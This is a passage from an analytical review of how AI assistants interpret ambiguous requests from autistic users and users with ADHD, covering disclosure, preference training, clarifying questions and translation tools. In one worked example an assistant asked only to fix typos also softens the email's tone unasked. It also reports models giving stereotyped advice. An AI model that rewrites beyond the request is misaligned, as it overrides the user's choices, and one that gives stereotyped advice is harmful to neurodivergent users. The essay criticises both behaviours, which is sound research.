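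The harm each mistake can do also differs between users. Urging someone to go out may harm them if they are close to burnout, but for someone who is lonely, advice to stay at home may be more harmful, especially if the model repeats it every week.

Ignoring the disclosure isn't neutral either. Wohn and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to mention autism unless they expect it to affect the answer. Kantharuban and colleagues make a similar distinction for race. A student who asks about universities and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" invites the model to use that information, while a student who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities does not. An autistic user who mentions autism when asking about the drinks has also invited some adaptation. The user may not have invited it if the assistant learned about their autism from a conversation about something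 else.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons not to

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 people, most of whom said they would disclose autism when asking a model for advice about relationships with others, including some who had harshly criticised the examples. Only one said they would not, because disclosure might change how the model phrased its answers. Another suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. This would reveal some stereotyped advice, but it doubles the work, and a model's answers can vary even when the question stays the same.

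Users can also describe a need without naming a diagnosis. The 12 disabled adults interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) mostly did this, and named diagnoses only for medical questions or when they expected the label to tell the assistant something useful. Only a few of them had ADHD, autism or a similar condition, but the approach would suit the user with the deleted paragraph. A user who writes "When I ask why, I want the reason" tells the model more about the question than one who writes "I'm autistic", and reveals less about themselves. But users have to know in advance how the model is likely to misread them.

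Participants in that study thought that an assistant wouldn't judge them for what they disclosed, but that the company behind it would keep their data. Some told the assistant more than they would tell a person because they had its lack of judgment in mind, while others told it less because they were thinking of the company.

Assistants' memory features make it harder to decide whether to disclose. Taheri and colleagues found that people were glad not to have to explain themselves again in each new conversation, but that information about their disability also came up where it wasn't relevant. An assistant might mention a diagnosis when the user is planning dinner, or apply it to a question asked on behalf of someone else. Taheri and colleagues also cite an analysis of 80 ChatGPT users in which the system had created 96% of the stored memories without a request, and 35% of the users had health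 information among them.

The most direct evidence on ADHD comes from *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies* (Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen, 2025), an interview study of 20 students with ADHD. The students thought disclosure might bring more personal help, but they worried about privacy and about feeling pressed to disclose. They were more comfortable with AI tutors than with systems that warn a university about struggling students, which they thought were more likely to stigmatise them. How willing they were to disclose depended partly on who could see the information, and those who had already told their university were more willing.

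Users' concern about who sees their data is reasonable. University of Vaasa's *Why disclosing an ADHD diagnosis at work*, which draws on a survey of nearly 300 Nordic adults with ADHD, describes how people still associate the condition with unruly boys and poor self-control. If an employer provides the assistant and can read the conversations, users who tell it about their diagnosis may also be disclosing it to their employer.

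### Users who do not disclose

Some users can't disclose a diagnosis because they don't have one. Women with ADHD are particularly likely to be diagnosed late or not at all, according to *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026).

People who suspect that they have ADHD may ask a model about it, and its answer could depend on irrelevant details. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan gave GPT-4o descriptions of ADHD symptoms and had it assign each one to "women", "men" or the unrelated word "basketball". It generally chose women more often than their share of adults with that type of ADHD. When the options were women's and men's first names, its choices ranged from nearly even to close to the clinical proportions. A small change in how a prompt indicates gender can therefore shift what the model associates with ADHD, though this forced choice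 doesn't show whether GPT-4o would suggest ADHD to a particular woman or man.

Others know their diagnosis and prefer to keep it private. If an assistant interprets these users well only after they disclose it, they must give up either some privacy or some accuracy, a choice neurotypical users don't face. Kantharuban and colleagues found a similar imbalance by race. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, because the models' defaults already suited them, while other users had to reveal more to get recommendations that reflected their background.

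## Does aligning to the typical interpretation impose one side's norms?

Defaults that suit neurotypical users best may be unfair to everyone else, or they may be unavoidable when one program serves so many people. The argument that they are unfair has five premises:

1. Where a user's words leave their intent open, an assistant needs a default reading.
2. Training sets that default by what most writers mean and what most raters approve.
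3. Some users regularly mean something else by the same words.
4. Those users therefore get more of the errors and do more of the rephrasing.
5. If the assistant could adapt at a lower cost than those users can, leaving the work to them is one-sided.

The first four claims are factual, but the fifth is a moral claim that depends on a fact about burdens, so someone could accept the others and still reject it.

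### Why an assistant needs a default

An assistant that receives only "Why did you delete that paragraph?" has to guess what the user meant or ask, and asking every time would be tiresome. OpenAI (2025) gave an example of a harmful wrong guess in an earlier version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wanted its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate.

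A critic could accept the first premise but deny that it leads to injustice, on the grounds that communication depends on shared conventions. If "Can you close the window?" had no usual meaning, people would have to spell out every request. On this view, a default reading is like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. The rule suits some drivers better than others, but everyone is better off with it than without.

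The comparison with driving doesn't hold in a private chat. Drivers need a single rule because they share the road, but an assistant can follow different conventions with different users without conflict. The critic has a stronger point when other people will read the result, as with an email, because the recipient will bring their own conventions.

### Where the default comes from

Developers do not tell their models to assume that every user is typical. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, while someone who asks for help improving an essay's flow probably doesn't want the content changed. Claude should look for "the most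 plausible interpretation", avoid unreasonable assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on using conversations and memories to work out what a person wants, and a new default on following relevant social norms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises both models that follow instructions "only literally" and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants.

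Both companies are right to ask what the individual user wants. But when a model has no information about the user, the most plausible interpretation is what most people would mean. Social norms also differ between groups, so following the relevant norms still requires deciding whose norms are relevant.

Raters influence the answer too, but developers do not appear to publish raters' neurotypes. If raters resembled the general population, fewer than one in ten would be autistic or have ADHD, judging by American diagnosis rates. The share could be higher, since work done alone at a keyboard may attract more autistic people than most jobs do, but this is a guess.

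Much more is known about what training does when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analysed "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data the model learns from. The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's interpretation of an ambiguous message would be another.

In standard preference training, a reward model learns a score u for each answer, so that the chance of raters preferring answer a to answer b is approximately

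e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, these scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on the share of comparisons each answer wins, averaged over the alternatives.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers to the question about the deleted paragraph. 77 of them take the question as a complaint, and 23 take it as a request for the reason. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for how much each rater likes each of three possible answers.

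| Answer | Score from the 77 | Score from the 23 | Average score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the paragraph | 10 | 0 | 7.7 | 77% |
| Explain the cut and offer to restore | 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 61.5% |
| Only explain the cut | 2 | 9 | 3.6 | 11.5% |

The second answer has the highest average score, and nobody dislikes it. It wins only the votes of the 23 against restoring but all 100 votes against explaining, so it wins 61.5% of its comparisons on average. Restoring wins 77%, so the trained model will restore the paragraph. The 77 prefer restoring by a single point and the 23 dislike it intensely, but a comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, not by how much.

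Under the Borda count, an answer can win even when most raters prefer a different one. If the raters split 60 to 40 in favor of restoring, restoring would win 60% of its comparisons, but the compromise would win 70% and come out on top. The 60% who prefer restoring could make it win by falsely ranking the compromise last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this voting rule gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

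The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

More raters of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average score when raters' scores vary at random and by similar amounts for every answer. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

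The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, but hidden context also shows up in real ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the models were trained on only one kind of rating, the answers themselves accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in estimated scores, depending on the kind, compared with 53% when both kinds were mixed without labels. Nobody seems to have run the same test with raters who interpret a message differently.

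Design choices can also impose norms. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025), 16 American researchers, designers and engineers described their work on human-like chatbots, robots and similar systems. Twelve had not considered the accessibility needs of neurodivergent users. Twelve also did not discuss how their work might affect what users or other developers regard as normal communication, which the abstract rounds up to "nearly all". One participant wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly", and another found text-only communication "overly robotic", although many autistic people prefer to communicate that way.

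The interviews don't show a uniform neurotypical ideal, however. Six participants wanted their systems to be serious and six wanted them to be simple, and both traits may suit many autistic users. Two of the 16 participants were neurodivergent. The study concerns personality and appearance more than the interpretation of requests, and its participants were not chosen to represent the companies behind the leading assistants. It is better evidence that developers seldom think about the question than that they have built in a particular answer.

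Defenders of current practice can reply that a default is only a starting point. A user can write "When I ask why, I want the reason", and both companies want their models to take such context into account. The theory supports this reply, because information stated in the conversation is no longer hidden, and a reward model can learn to rank the answers differently for that user.

This reply narrows the second premise but doesn't refute it. Defaults still matter in first messages and for users who don't know how the assistant is likely to misread them. Writing the instruction is also work that users whom the default suits don't have to do.

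### How regular the departures are

The third premise has the least evidence. The best example is still de Marchena and colleagues' remark that autistic people often ask clarifying questions out of politeness, but they give no figure. In experiments, autistic adults recognised requests and hints about as well as other people, which suggests that they know many of the majority's conventions, at least as listeners. Researchers have hardly studied what adults with ADHD write.

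Sceptics can also point out that people within a neurotype may differ from each other more than the neurotypes differ on average. In Williams and colleagues' recordings, for example, speaking styles did not divide neatly by neurotype. If that is typical, it makes little sense to speak of an autistic norm and a neurotypical norm, and an assistant that applied them would misread many people in both groups.

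But the premise requires only that some individuals have regular habits that differ from the default. If someone asks "why" out of curiosity nine times in ten, an assistant that always assumes a complaint will misread them that often, whatever their diagnosis. Habits vary widely within groups, so every group includes such people.

The variation does weaken the claim that neurotypical people's norms are being imposed on autistic people and people with ADHD. That claim depends on the groups meaning different things by the same request, and nobody has measured such a difference. Until someone does, it is safer to say that the default favours the most common habits, and that autistic and ADHD users may be over-represented among people with other habits.

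### Who bears the errors and the rephrasing

If the second and third premises are true, the errors must be unequal, as in the invented example with two groups of users. The extra rephrasing is harder to document. In the preface to a dissertation on AI and autism, Rizvi, who is neurodivergent, describes self-censoring and deliberately using simpler language to sound more "human" at a time when AI detectors may flag a person's own prose. Rizvi was responding to detectors rather than assistants, but rephrasing for an assistant is the same kind of work.

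However, Carik and colleagues' Reddit sample and the study of two advisers both suggest that autistic users often like how models communicate. Park and colleagues also cite research in which autistic people needed much less physical and mental effort to express themselves when they used communication devices based on language models. Models may therefore reduce the amount of rephrasing some users have to do overall, even if they sometimes add to it.

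This is a strong objection to any claim that assistants leave autistic users worse off overall, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise. The users who praise models are comparing them with other people, many of whom have been impatient or unkind, while the premise is about how autistic users fare compared with other users of the same model. A model could misread an autistic person less often than their colleagues do and still misread that person more often than it misreads the colleagues.

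Many users also praise the clarity of the answers. Clarity helps the reader, but it doesn't show that the model understood the question, and a user who gets a clear answer to the wrong question still has to ask again.

### What adapting would cost

A model that took everyone literally by default would fail most people, as a critic of the fifth premise could point out. People who hint would find it maddening.

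But an assistant can adapt without being literal with everyone. The second answer in the table, which gives the reason and offers to restore the paragraph, is one point worse for each of the 77 raters and ten points better for each of the 23. The majority only have one more sentence to read. An assistant can also change how it interprets "why" for a single user without affecting anyone else. Adapting doesn't tire the assistant, whereas a person who rewords every question has to keep making the effort.

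Adapting isn't always so easy. If the assistant is about to send an email or delete a file, it can't act on both readings, so it has to ask which one the user meant or risk choosing the wrong one. Adaptation also makes replies longer or more tentative for other users, and some will get worse answers because the assistant wrongly concluded that they were unusual. The developer has to pay for the research and testing. A company could reasonably say that it owes its users a good product, but not one that is equally good for each of them.

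The premise is therefore more convincing for some tasks than for others. In ordinary chat, where an assistant can cover both readings in a sentence and mistakes are easy to undo, leaving the work to people whom the default doesn't suit would be hard to justify. When the assistant takes irreversible actions, the downsides are less clear, and a well-timed question may be the most that users can fairly expect.

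### Whether a model can be a party to the double empathy problem

Milton wrote of a breakdown between "two differently disposed social actors", meaning people. Park and colleagues say that language models have neither empathy nor social cognition, and they offer the double empathy problem only as a guide for designers.

There is a case for going further than they do, because the user and the model can each misread the other. Suppose the assistant writes "You may want to double-check row 14". The model learned that phrase from people who mostly use it as a polite way to say something is wrong. A user who takes it as an optional suggestion will leave the error in place. This is the kind of mistake about common ground that Williams and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require either side to be capable of empathy.

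Still, Milton was most concerned with how a breakdown in understanding feels to each person and who gets blamed for it, and those concerns don't carry over to language models. As far as anyone knows, a model has nothing at stake in the conversation. It also can't share responsibility for the breakdown, although its developer can.

It seems better to say that the model passes on the habits of interpretation of the writers, raters and designers who shaped it. These people are social actors, and an autistic user may run into their assumptions through the model. None of the five premises depends on whether the model itself is a social actor, because an assistant can put the burden on one group of users either way.

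Whether aligning to the typical interpretation imposes one side's norms depends largely on the model's task. When the model interprets a user's own request, all that matters is what that user wants, and how most people use language is only evidence of that. A wrong guess usually means the user has to send another message.

When a language model advises a user about other people, the user needs to know the majority's habits. If a colleague will hear "Why did you do that?" as a reproach, the model should tell the user. The advice becomes one-sided when it treats the autistic person as the source of every difficulty. In Park and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o-mini had autistic students report trouble because their partner was not autistic in 76% of conversations, and had non-autistic students report trouble because their partner was autistic in 35%. A model that associates autism so strongly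 with struggling may focus its advice on the autistic person's behaviour when the other person could just as easily change.

A model can do the most harm when it judges between people, because it turns a common habit into a standard that someone can fail. GPT-4o did this when it picked the direct speaker as the one who should improve. Rizvi and colleagues cite research on hiring software that may treat a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. Applicants aren't in a conversation with the software, so they can't rephrase anything and may never learn that it misread them.

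### A question taken as a complaint

All five premises apply to the deleted paragraph if some users ask such questions mainly out of curiosity. The harm in a single case is small, usually an unwanted apology and a second attempt.

This case also shows that written guidelines and preference training can conflict. Mowshowitz writes that, under OpenAI's new guidance, the model should cover all its bases, where possible, when a question is ambiguous. The answer that best fits this guidance explains the cut and offers to restore the paragraph. But the 100 raters in the example, who compare answers two at a time, would train the model to restore it without explaining. A developer that publishes sensible guidance on ambiguity could therefore still produce a model that follows the majority, unless it also instructs raters to reward answers that cover both readings.

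### A blunt email softened without being asked

A user asks the assistant to fix the typos in an email that reads, "The figures you sent are wrong. Send the corrected ones by Friday." The assistant corrects the spelling and also adds a greeting, a line of thanks and "if you get a chance".

The first premise hardly applies here, because "fix the typos" is a clear request. An assistant that rewrites the tone is applying a standard of politeness that the user never mentioned, rather than choosing between two plausible readings of the request. If the user doesn't notice the change, the colleague may think the Friday deadline is only a suggestion.

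Aligning to the typical interpretation has some justification, because people do have standards that they leave unstated. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect such "background desiderata", for example by not switching to a different programming language. Politeness could be one of these, since most people probably don't want to offend their colleagues. But their essay example suggests that a model shouldn't add politeness when asked only to fix typos, since a user who wants better flow doesn't want new content, and fixing typos is an even smaller request.

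OpenAI's guidance, in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, covers a similar email. If a user might later regret sending an angry message, the model can point this out and help the user reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. That seems right for angry emails, but the model first has to recognise them, and a message can be blunt without being angry. If the model confuses the two, it will keep asking direct people to reconsider feelings they don't have.

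The colleague's reaction still matters because the email is a message between people, which is where the argument from shared conventions is strongest. The assistant can fix the typos, leave the wording alone and add that some readers may find the email abrupt. Saying this once is probably enough, since a user who gets the same remark about every email will reasonably conclude that the assistant considers their normal way of writing a fault.

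### A user who asks to seem normal

Another user writes, "I have a job interview on Monday. Help me seem normal." This time the user asks for the majority's norms, and the assistant has to decide whether to provide them.

There are good reasons to help. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and they observe that people find paternalism and moralising disrespectful. The user may also be right about the interview, since autistic people made poor first impressions in Sasson and colleagues' experiment, and masking can be a sensible response to unfair treatment.

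The reasons for caution come from research on the effects of masking. Rizvi and colleagues cite work on its negative effect on autistic people's well-being, and Gupta and Buryi cite a link with poorer mental health. Neither team measured masking, and such a link can arise in several ways. Masking may wear people down, or people who are already anxious may mask more. Bad treatment may also lead people to mask and make them unhappy, in which case they would feel little relief if they stopped masking while the treatment continued.

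This is enough evidence for an assistant to take the possible harm seriously, especially if the user is asking how to behave all day, every day. It is a much weaker reason to refuse help with a single interview. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, but they leave Claude to judge how to balance the two.

The outcome also affects other autistic people. Rizvi and colleagues cite studies in which familiarity with an autistic person, or training in autism acceptance, improved non-autistic people's attitudes. If assistants coached every autistic applicant to pass as neurotypical, interviewers would meet fewer openly autistic people and might come to expect even more conformity. But it would be unfair to make someone who needs a job responsible for educating the interviewer.

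So the assistant should help with the interview, and can mention that keeping up an act for long may be exhausting. It could also ask what the user means by "normal", since they may be worried about something specific, such as eye contact or rambling answers. If it only replied that nobody needs to be normal, it would be imposing its own norm on someone who had asked for something else.

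## Ways to interpret users without assuming one norm

An assistant that asks a job applicant what they mean by "normal" avoids a wrong guess, but the applicant then has another message to answer. A model can also learn a user's habits during a conversation. Developers can train it on the judgments of more than one group, and some have built tools that explain autistic people's wording to neurotypical people and vice versa.

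### When a question is worth asking

A model should ask when the question costs the user less than they can expect to lose from a guess. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces this idea to Paek and Horvitz, who in 2000 treated the choice between asking and acting as a decision under uncertainty. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a question as

(expected result of acting after the answer) − (expected result of acting now),

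and have the model ask only if this value exceeds the question's cost in time and effort. In their tests, which included medical diagnosis and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

In the invented example, 77% of the people who ask "Why did you delete that paragraph?" want it back. If a wrong guess causes a loss of L, a model that restores the paragraph has an expected loss of 0.23L. Asking would remove this loss if it always revealed what the user wanted, so a model that minimises average loss should ask only if the question itself causes a loss of less than 0.23L.

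The loss from guessing differs greatly between the two groups, averaging 0.2L for users in the larger group and 0.8L for users in the smaller one. If the effort of answering a question is equivalent to a loss of 0.5L, the model won't ask, because asking would leave the average user 0.27L worse off. But a user in the smaller group would be 0.3L better off with the question, and 0.8L better off if answering took no effort.

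Answers can also mislead. *CAPTURE* (2026) proves that, in a simplified choice between two options, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong guess exceeds the penalty for asking plus the answer's error rate. If one answer in ten misled the model, the penalty for asking would have to be less than 0.13L.

The model also needs a realistic estimate of how often it guesses wrong. If it were 99% sure that the user was complaining, asking a question would seem to be worth only 0.01L. Overconfidence is a particular risk with unusual users because, as *Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out, what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another.

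Sometimes it is better for an assistant to guess and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates what it would learn from a correction as well as from a question. It asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers.

In the case of the deleted paragraph, if a wrong guess means only one extra message for the user, a question does too, and even the smaller group is better off with a guess. There is more reason to ask when a wrong guess is hard to undo or hurtful, or when the user won't correct it. Users who blame their own wording for a bad answer, as one ADHD user on Reddit did, may give up.

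### Training models to ask, and what the questions cost

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unless trained or told to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well but also called many clear ones ambiguous. When the same models simply had to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

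Newer models do little better. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 detailed requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each, one that obscured the goal and one that also left out details. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests. The table shows how often the smaller model Qwen3.5-27B asked, before and after the researchers tried to change its behaviour.

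| Qwen3.5-27B | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more questions whether or not it needed to, while training taught it to recognise when it needed to ask. To produce the training data, a stronger model that could see the missing information proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. Zhang and colleagues scored each question by how much information it recovered and how complete the final answer was likely to be. They then trained Qwen to favour the highest-scoring questions.

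Other projects use different rewards. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information it gains, and *When and What to Ask* (2026) also penalises models that answer too soon. Models also need to stop asking at the right time. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how efficiently they ask and when they stop.

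It is uncertain whether such training would help with the deleted paragraph. Zhang and colleagues' vague requests, such as "Help me work on this article", lack information that almost any reader would notice is missing, but the question about the paragraph seems complete to anyone who is sure what it means. The simulated users also always cooperated, whereas real users may ignore a question or answer only part of it.

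In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 adults use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions before each recommendation and took the answers into account. These participants were more satisfied and felt better understood than the other half, and they generally didn't find the questions much effort.

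They also checked the recommendations less carefully. Some recommendations broke a requirement the participant had been given, such as a spending limit. Participants accepted 52% of these unchanged if the assistant had asked questions, and 39% if it had not. When it had asked, they also accepted more of the correct recommendations, which is a benefit. But people may take the questions as a sign that the assistant has understood them, and then miss its mistakes.

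Zheng and colleagues did not report participants' neurotypes, so the questions may be more tiring for some users than these results suggest. The review *ADHD* describes a summary of 34 meta-analyses in which people with ADHD scored about half a standard deviation lower on working memory. Across mental abilities, the differences were larger in children than in adults. A user who has to stop and answer three questions might lose track of the original task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how much harm it does.

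Questions could also help people with ADHD by prompting them for details they left out. A written question stays on the screen, so it is easier to return to than a spoken one. A short reminder of the task might also help. *Understood* (2025) tested a mixed-reality aid that gave adults with ADHD summaries and suggestions during conversations. With the aid, they recovered faster from pauses and off-topic replies, though they may not have had fewer of them.

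Follow-up questions may also put off autistic users, as they did most of the workers in Jang and colleagues' study. One question with two clear options would probably burden them less than an open-ended interview.

### Learning from earlier messages

A model can use a user's earlier messages to interpret a new one. Suppose the user has already asked "why" about three other edits, and each time turned out to want only the reason. In the example, a member of the larger group means such a question literally 20% of the time, and a member of the smaller group 80%. The chance of three literal questions in a row is therefore 0.2³, or 0.008, in the larger group and 0.8³, or 0.512, in the smaller one.

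Bayes' rule combines these figures with the groups' sizes. The chance that the user belongs to the smaller group is now

(0.05 × 0.512) / (0.05 × 0.512 + 0.95 × 0.008) = 0.0256 / 0.0332 ≈ 0.77.

The chance that the next question means "put it back" is then 0.23 × 0.8 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 34%, so the model should now explain the cut.

| Literal questions so far | Chance of smaller group | Chance of "put it back" | Best guess |
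|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 77% | Restore |
| 1 | 17% | 70% | Restore |
| 2 | 46% | 53% | Restore |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | Explain |

Each literal question quadruples the odds that the user belongs to the smaller group, so three questions raise them from 1:19 to 64:19. One complaint then divides the odds by four, which makes "put it back" the more likely meaning again. After two literal questions, the model has a 47% chance of guessing wrong, so a clarifying question is about twice as useful as it was at the start.

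The main drawback is for the smaller group, whose literal questions the model misreads until it has seen enough of them. The model also needs a sign that it was wrong, such as the reply "I only wanted to know why", and it gets none if the user stays silent. The calculation assumes the questions are independent, but three questions asked in one burst of curiosity are weaker evidence than three asked on different days.

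If the assistant has no memory, the odds go back to 1 to 19 in every new conversation. A stored note can prevent this, such as "This user usually wants a reason when they ask why." Users can skip the learning period by stating this preference themselves. Gupta and Buryi found that explicit instructions were much more effective than a user profile at reducing advice to mask.

This calculation doesn't use a diagnosis. The smaller group is defined only by what its members usually mean by one kind of question, so a neurotypical user with the same habit would benefit equally. A developer could instead have the model guess from someone's writing that they are autistic and then apply what it has learned about autistic people. But a wrong guess could lead to the stereotyped advice that Wohn and colleagues found, and even a correct guess could reveal something the user has kept private or doesn't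 know.

Chambers and Kelley describe at least two studies that trained classifiers to predict from tweets whether the writer was autistic. Jaiswal and Washington, who conducted one of the studies, suggested that their work could help with early diagnosis. They later published an addendum about the potential for harm, acknowledged that the people who wrote the tweets had not explicitly consented, and deleted their models and data.

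### Training on more than one norm

A model can't learn from the conversation before answering a user's first message, so it relies on its default. Standard preference training gives each answer a single score. In the earlier example with 100 raters, these scores follow the Borda count and rank restoring the paragraph first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model instead estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that raters disagree, and a cautious developer can then avoid answers that some of them rate very badly.

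In the example, such a developer would choose the answer that explains the cut and offers to restore the paragraph, because no rater dislikes it. A developer could also train a separate reward model for each group and look for answers that serve the worst-served group well. The developer would need to know each rater's group, and the majority would sometimes get slightly worse answers.

Neither method helps if the data doesn't include the minority's judgments. If 1 in 31 raters were autistic and three raters judged each pair of answers, about 91% of the pairs would have no autistic rater. It is unclear whether any developer has deliberately recruited autistic people or people with ADHD as raters for preference training.

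Recruiting them might not be enough either, because an autistic rater who judges answers to a stranger's message still has to guess what the stranger meant. In the Ghent experiment, autistic viewers had no advantage at guessing other autistic people's thoughts. It would be better to have people rate answers to their own requests.

An easier way to serve users with different norms is to train the model to consider several interpretations of a request and answer each one in the same reply, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) does. This works well when there are few interpretations and the answers are short, but it could make long replies tedious.

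### Tools that explain people to each other

Some researchers use language models to help autistic and neurotypical people understand each other. Haroon and Dogar (2024) built *TwIPS*, a texting app for autistic users that runs on GPT-4. One feature explains the tone and meaning of incoming messages, including sarcasm and emojis. Another predicts how the recipient will react to a draft, and a third offers a softer version if the draft seems blunt.

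Eight autistic adults, half of them formally diagnosed, tried the app by chatting with an AI character. Seven wanted to keep using all three features. On a 1-to-7 scale, their wish to keep using each feature averaged 6.25 for the explanations, 5.88 for the predicted reactions and 5.13 for the softer versions. The softer versions sometimes toned down the emotion too much or didn't sound like the user. One participant likened the automatic checks to the sword of Damocles, a constant threat overhead.

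TwIPS may save its users from asking friends whether a message sounds all right. But its suggestions only soften the autistic person's message, so that person still does the adapting. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* likewise found that autistic users bear the burden of adapting every day, even though they use ChatGPT to translate in both directions.

Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBridge*, tried to shift some of the work of communication to neurotypical people. A user of their platform types a message to a direct, literal AI character, and the software offers three versions of it, two of which could cause a misunderstanding. If the user picks one of those two, the character may ask what they meant, and the software explains how an autistic person might have understood the message. The researchers left autism out of the prompts to avoid the model's existing biases.

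Three autistic advisers reviewed the design. They recommended that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" when a message is unclear, because this was closer to how they deal with uncertainty themselves.

Twelve neurotypical people tested NeuroBridge. Their average agreement that it helped them recognise differences in communication style was 5.83 out of 7. But some came away with stereotypes. One thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Participants also tended to agree that social skills training can benefit autistic people.

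Most participants readily accepted the character as an accurate portrayal of autism, but nine of the twelve had at most very basic knowledge of autistic communication, so their acceptance is poor evidence of accuracy. In one scenario, the character may take "Can you open the window?" as a question about ability, yet autistic adults in Deliens and colleagues' experiment recognised such requests as often as neurotypical adults did. Haroon and colleagues warn that people may accept AI-generated misrepresentations of disability just as easily.

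*NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with a control group. Thirty neurotypical adults chatted with Alex, a simulated autistic partner whose Friday pizza night they had disrupted by bringing home Thai food. Half of them also saw an estimate of Alex's stress, explanations of what Alex might be feeling and suggestions for what to say.

Before and after the chat, participants rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. One was that most communication problems would go away if autistic people adopted typical social rules. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points in the group with the extra help and rose by 0.30 in the other group. The median conversation took 8 turns with help and 11 without, which is 27% fewer, although the abstract gives 37%. Alex's estimated stress at the end did not differ significantly between the groups.

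The control group's result suggests that practice without explanation may make people less understanding. The evidence for NeuroWise is limited because Tang and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after one simulated chat and left involving autistic collaborators to future work. GPT-4o-mini, which played Alex, also portrayed autistic students as dependent on their classmates in Park and colleagues' simulations, so participants may have learned to get along with the model's portrayal of an autistic person. Neither the NeuroWise study nor the other two tested whether people understood a real conversation partner better.

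These tools work on messages between people, but an assistant could also explain how it interpreted a user's message. Participants in the TwIPS study suggested letting senders see and correct the app's interpretation of their messages. An assistant could allow this by writing, "I took that as an objection, so I've put the paragraph back."

### The same question, four responses

The table shows how each approach might handle "Why did you delete that paragraph?" None of them requires the user to disclose a diagnosis.

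| Approach | Likely response | Main cost | Personal information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | "Would you like the reason, or the paragraph back?" | Every user has another message to answer | None |
| Learning from the conversation | Restores the paragraph at first, and explains after three literal questions | The model misreads the user early on | The user's earlier messages |
| Training on several norms | Explains the cut and offers to restore the paragraph | Longer replies, and the work of recruiting raters | Possibly the raters' neurotypes |
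| Explaining its reading | Restores the paragraph and says that it took the question as an objection | The user has to correct a wrong reading | None |

In ordinary chat, the reply that explains the cut and offers to restore the paragraph seems the best one to try first. The user's next message will often show which part they wanted, so the model doesn't need to ask a separate question.
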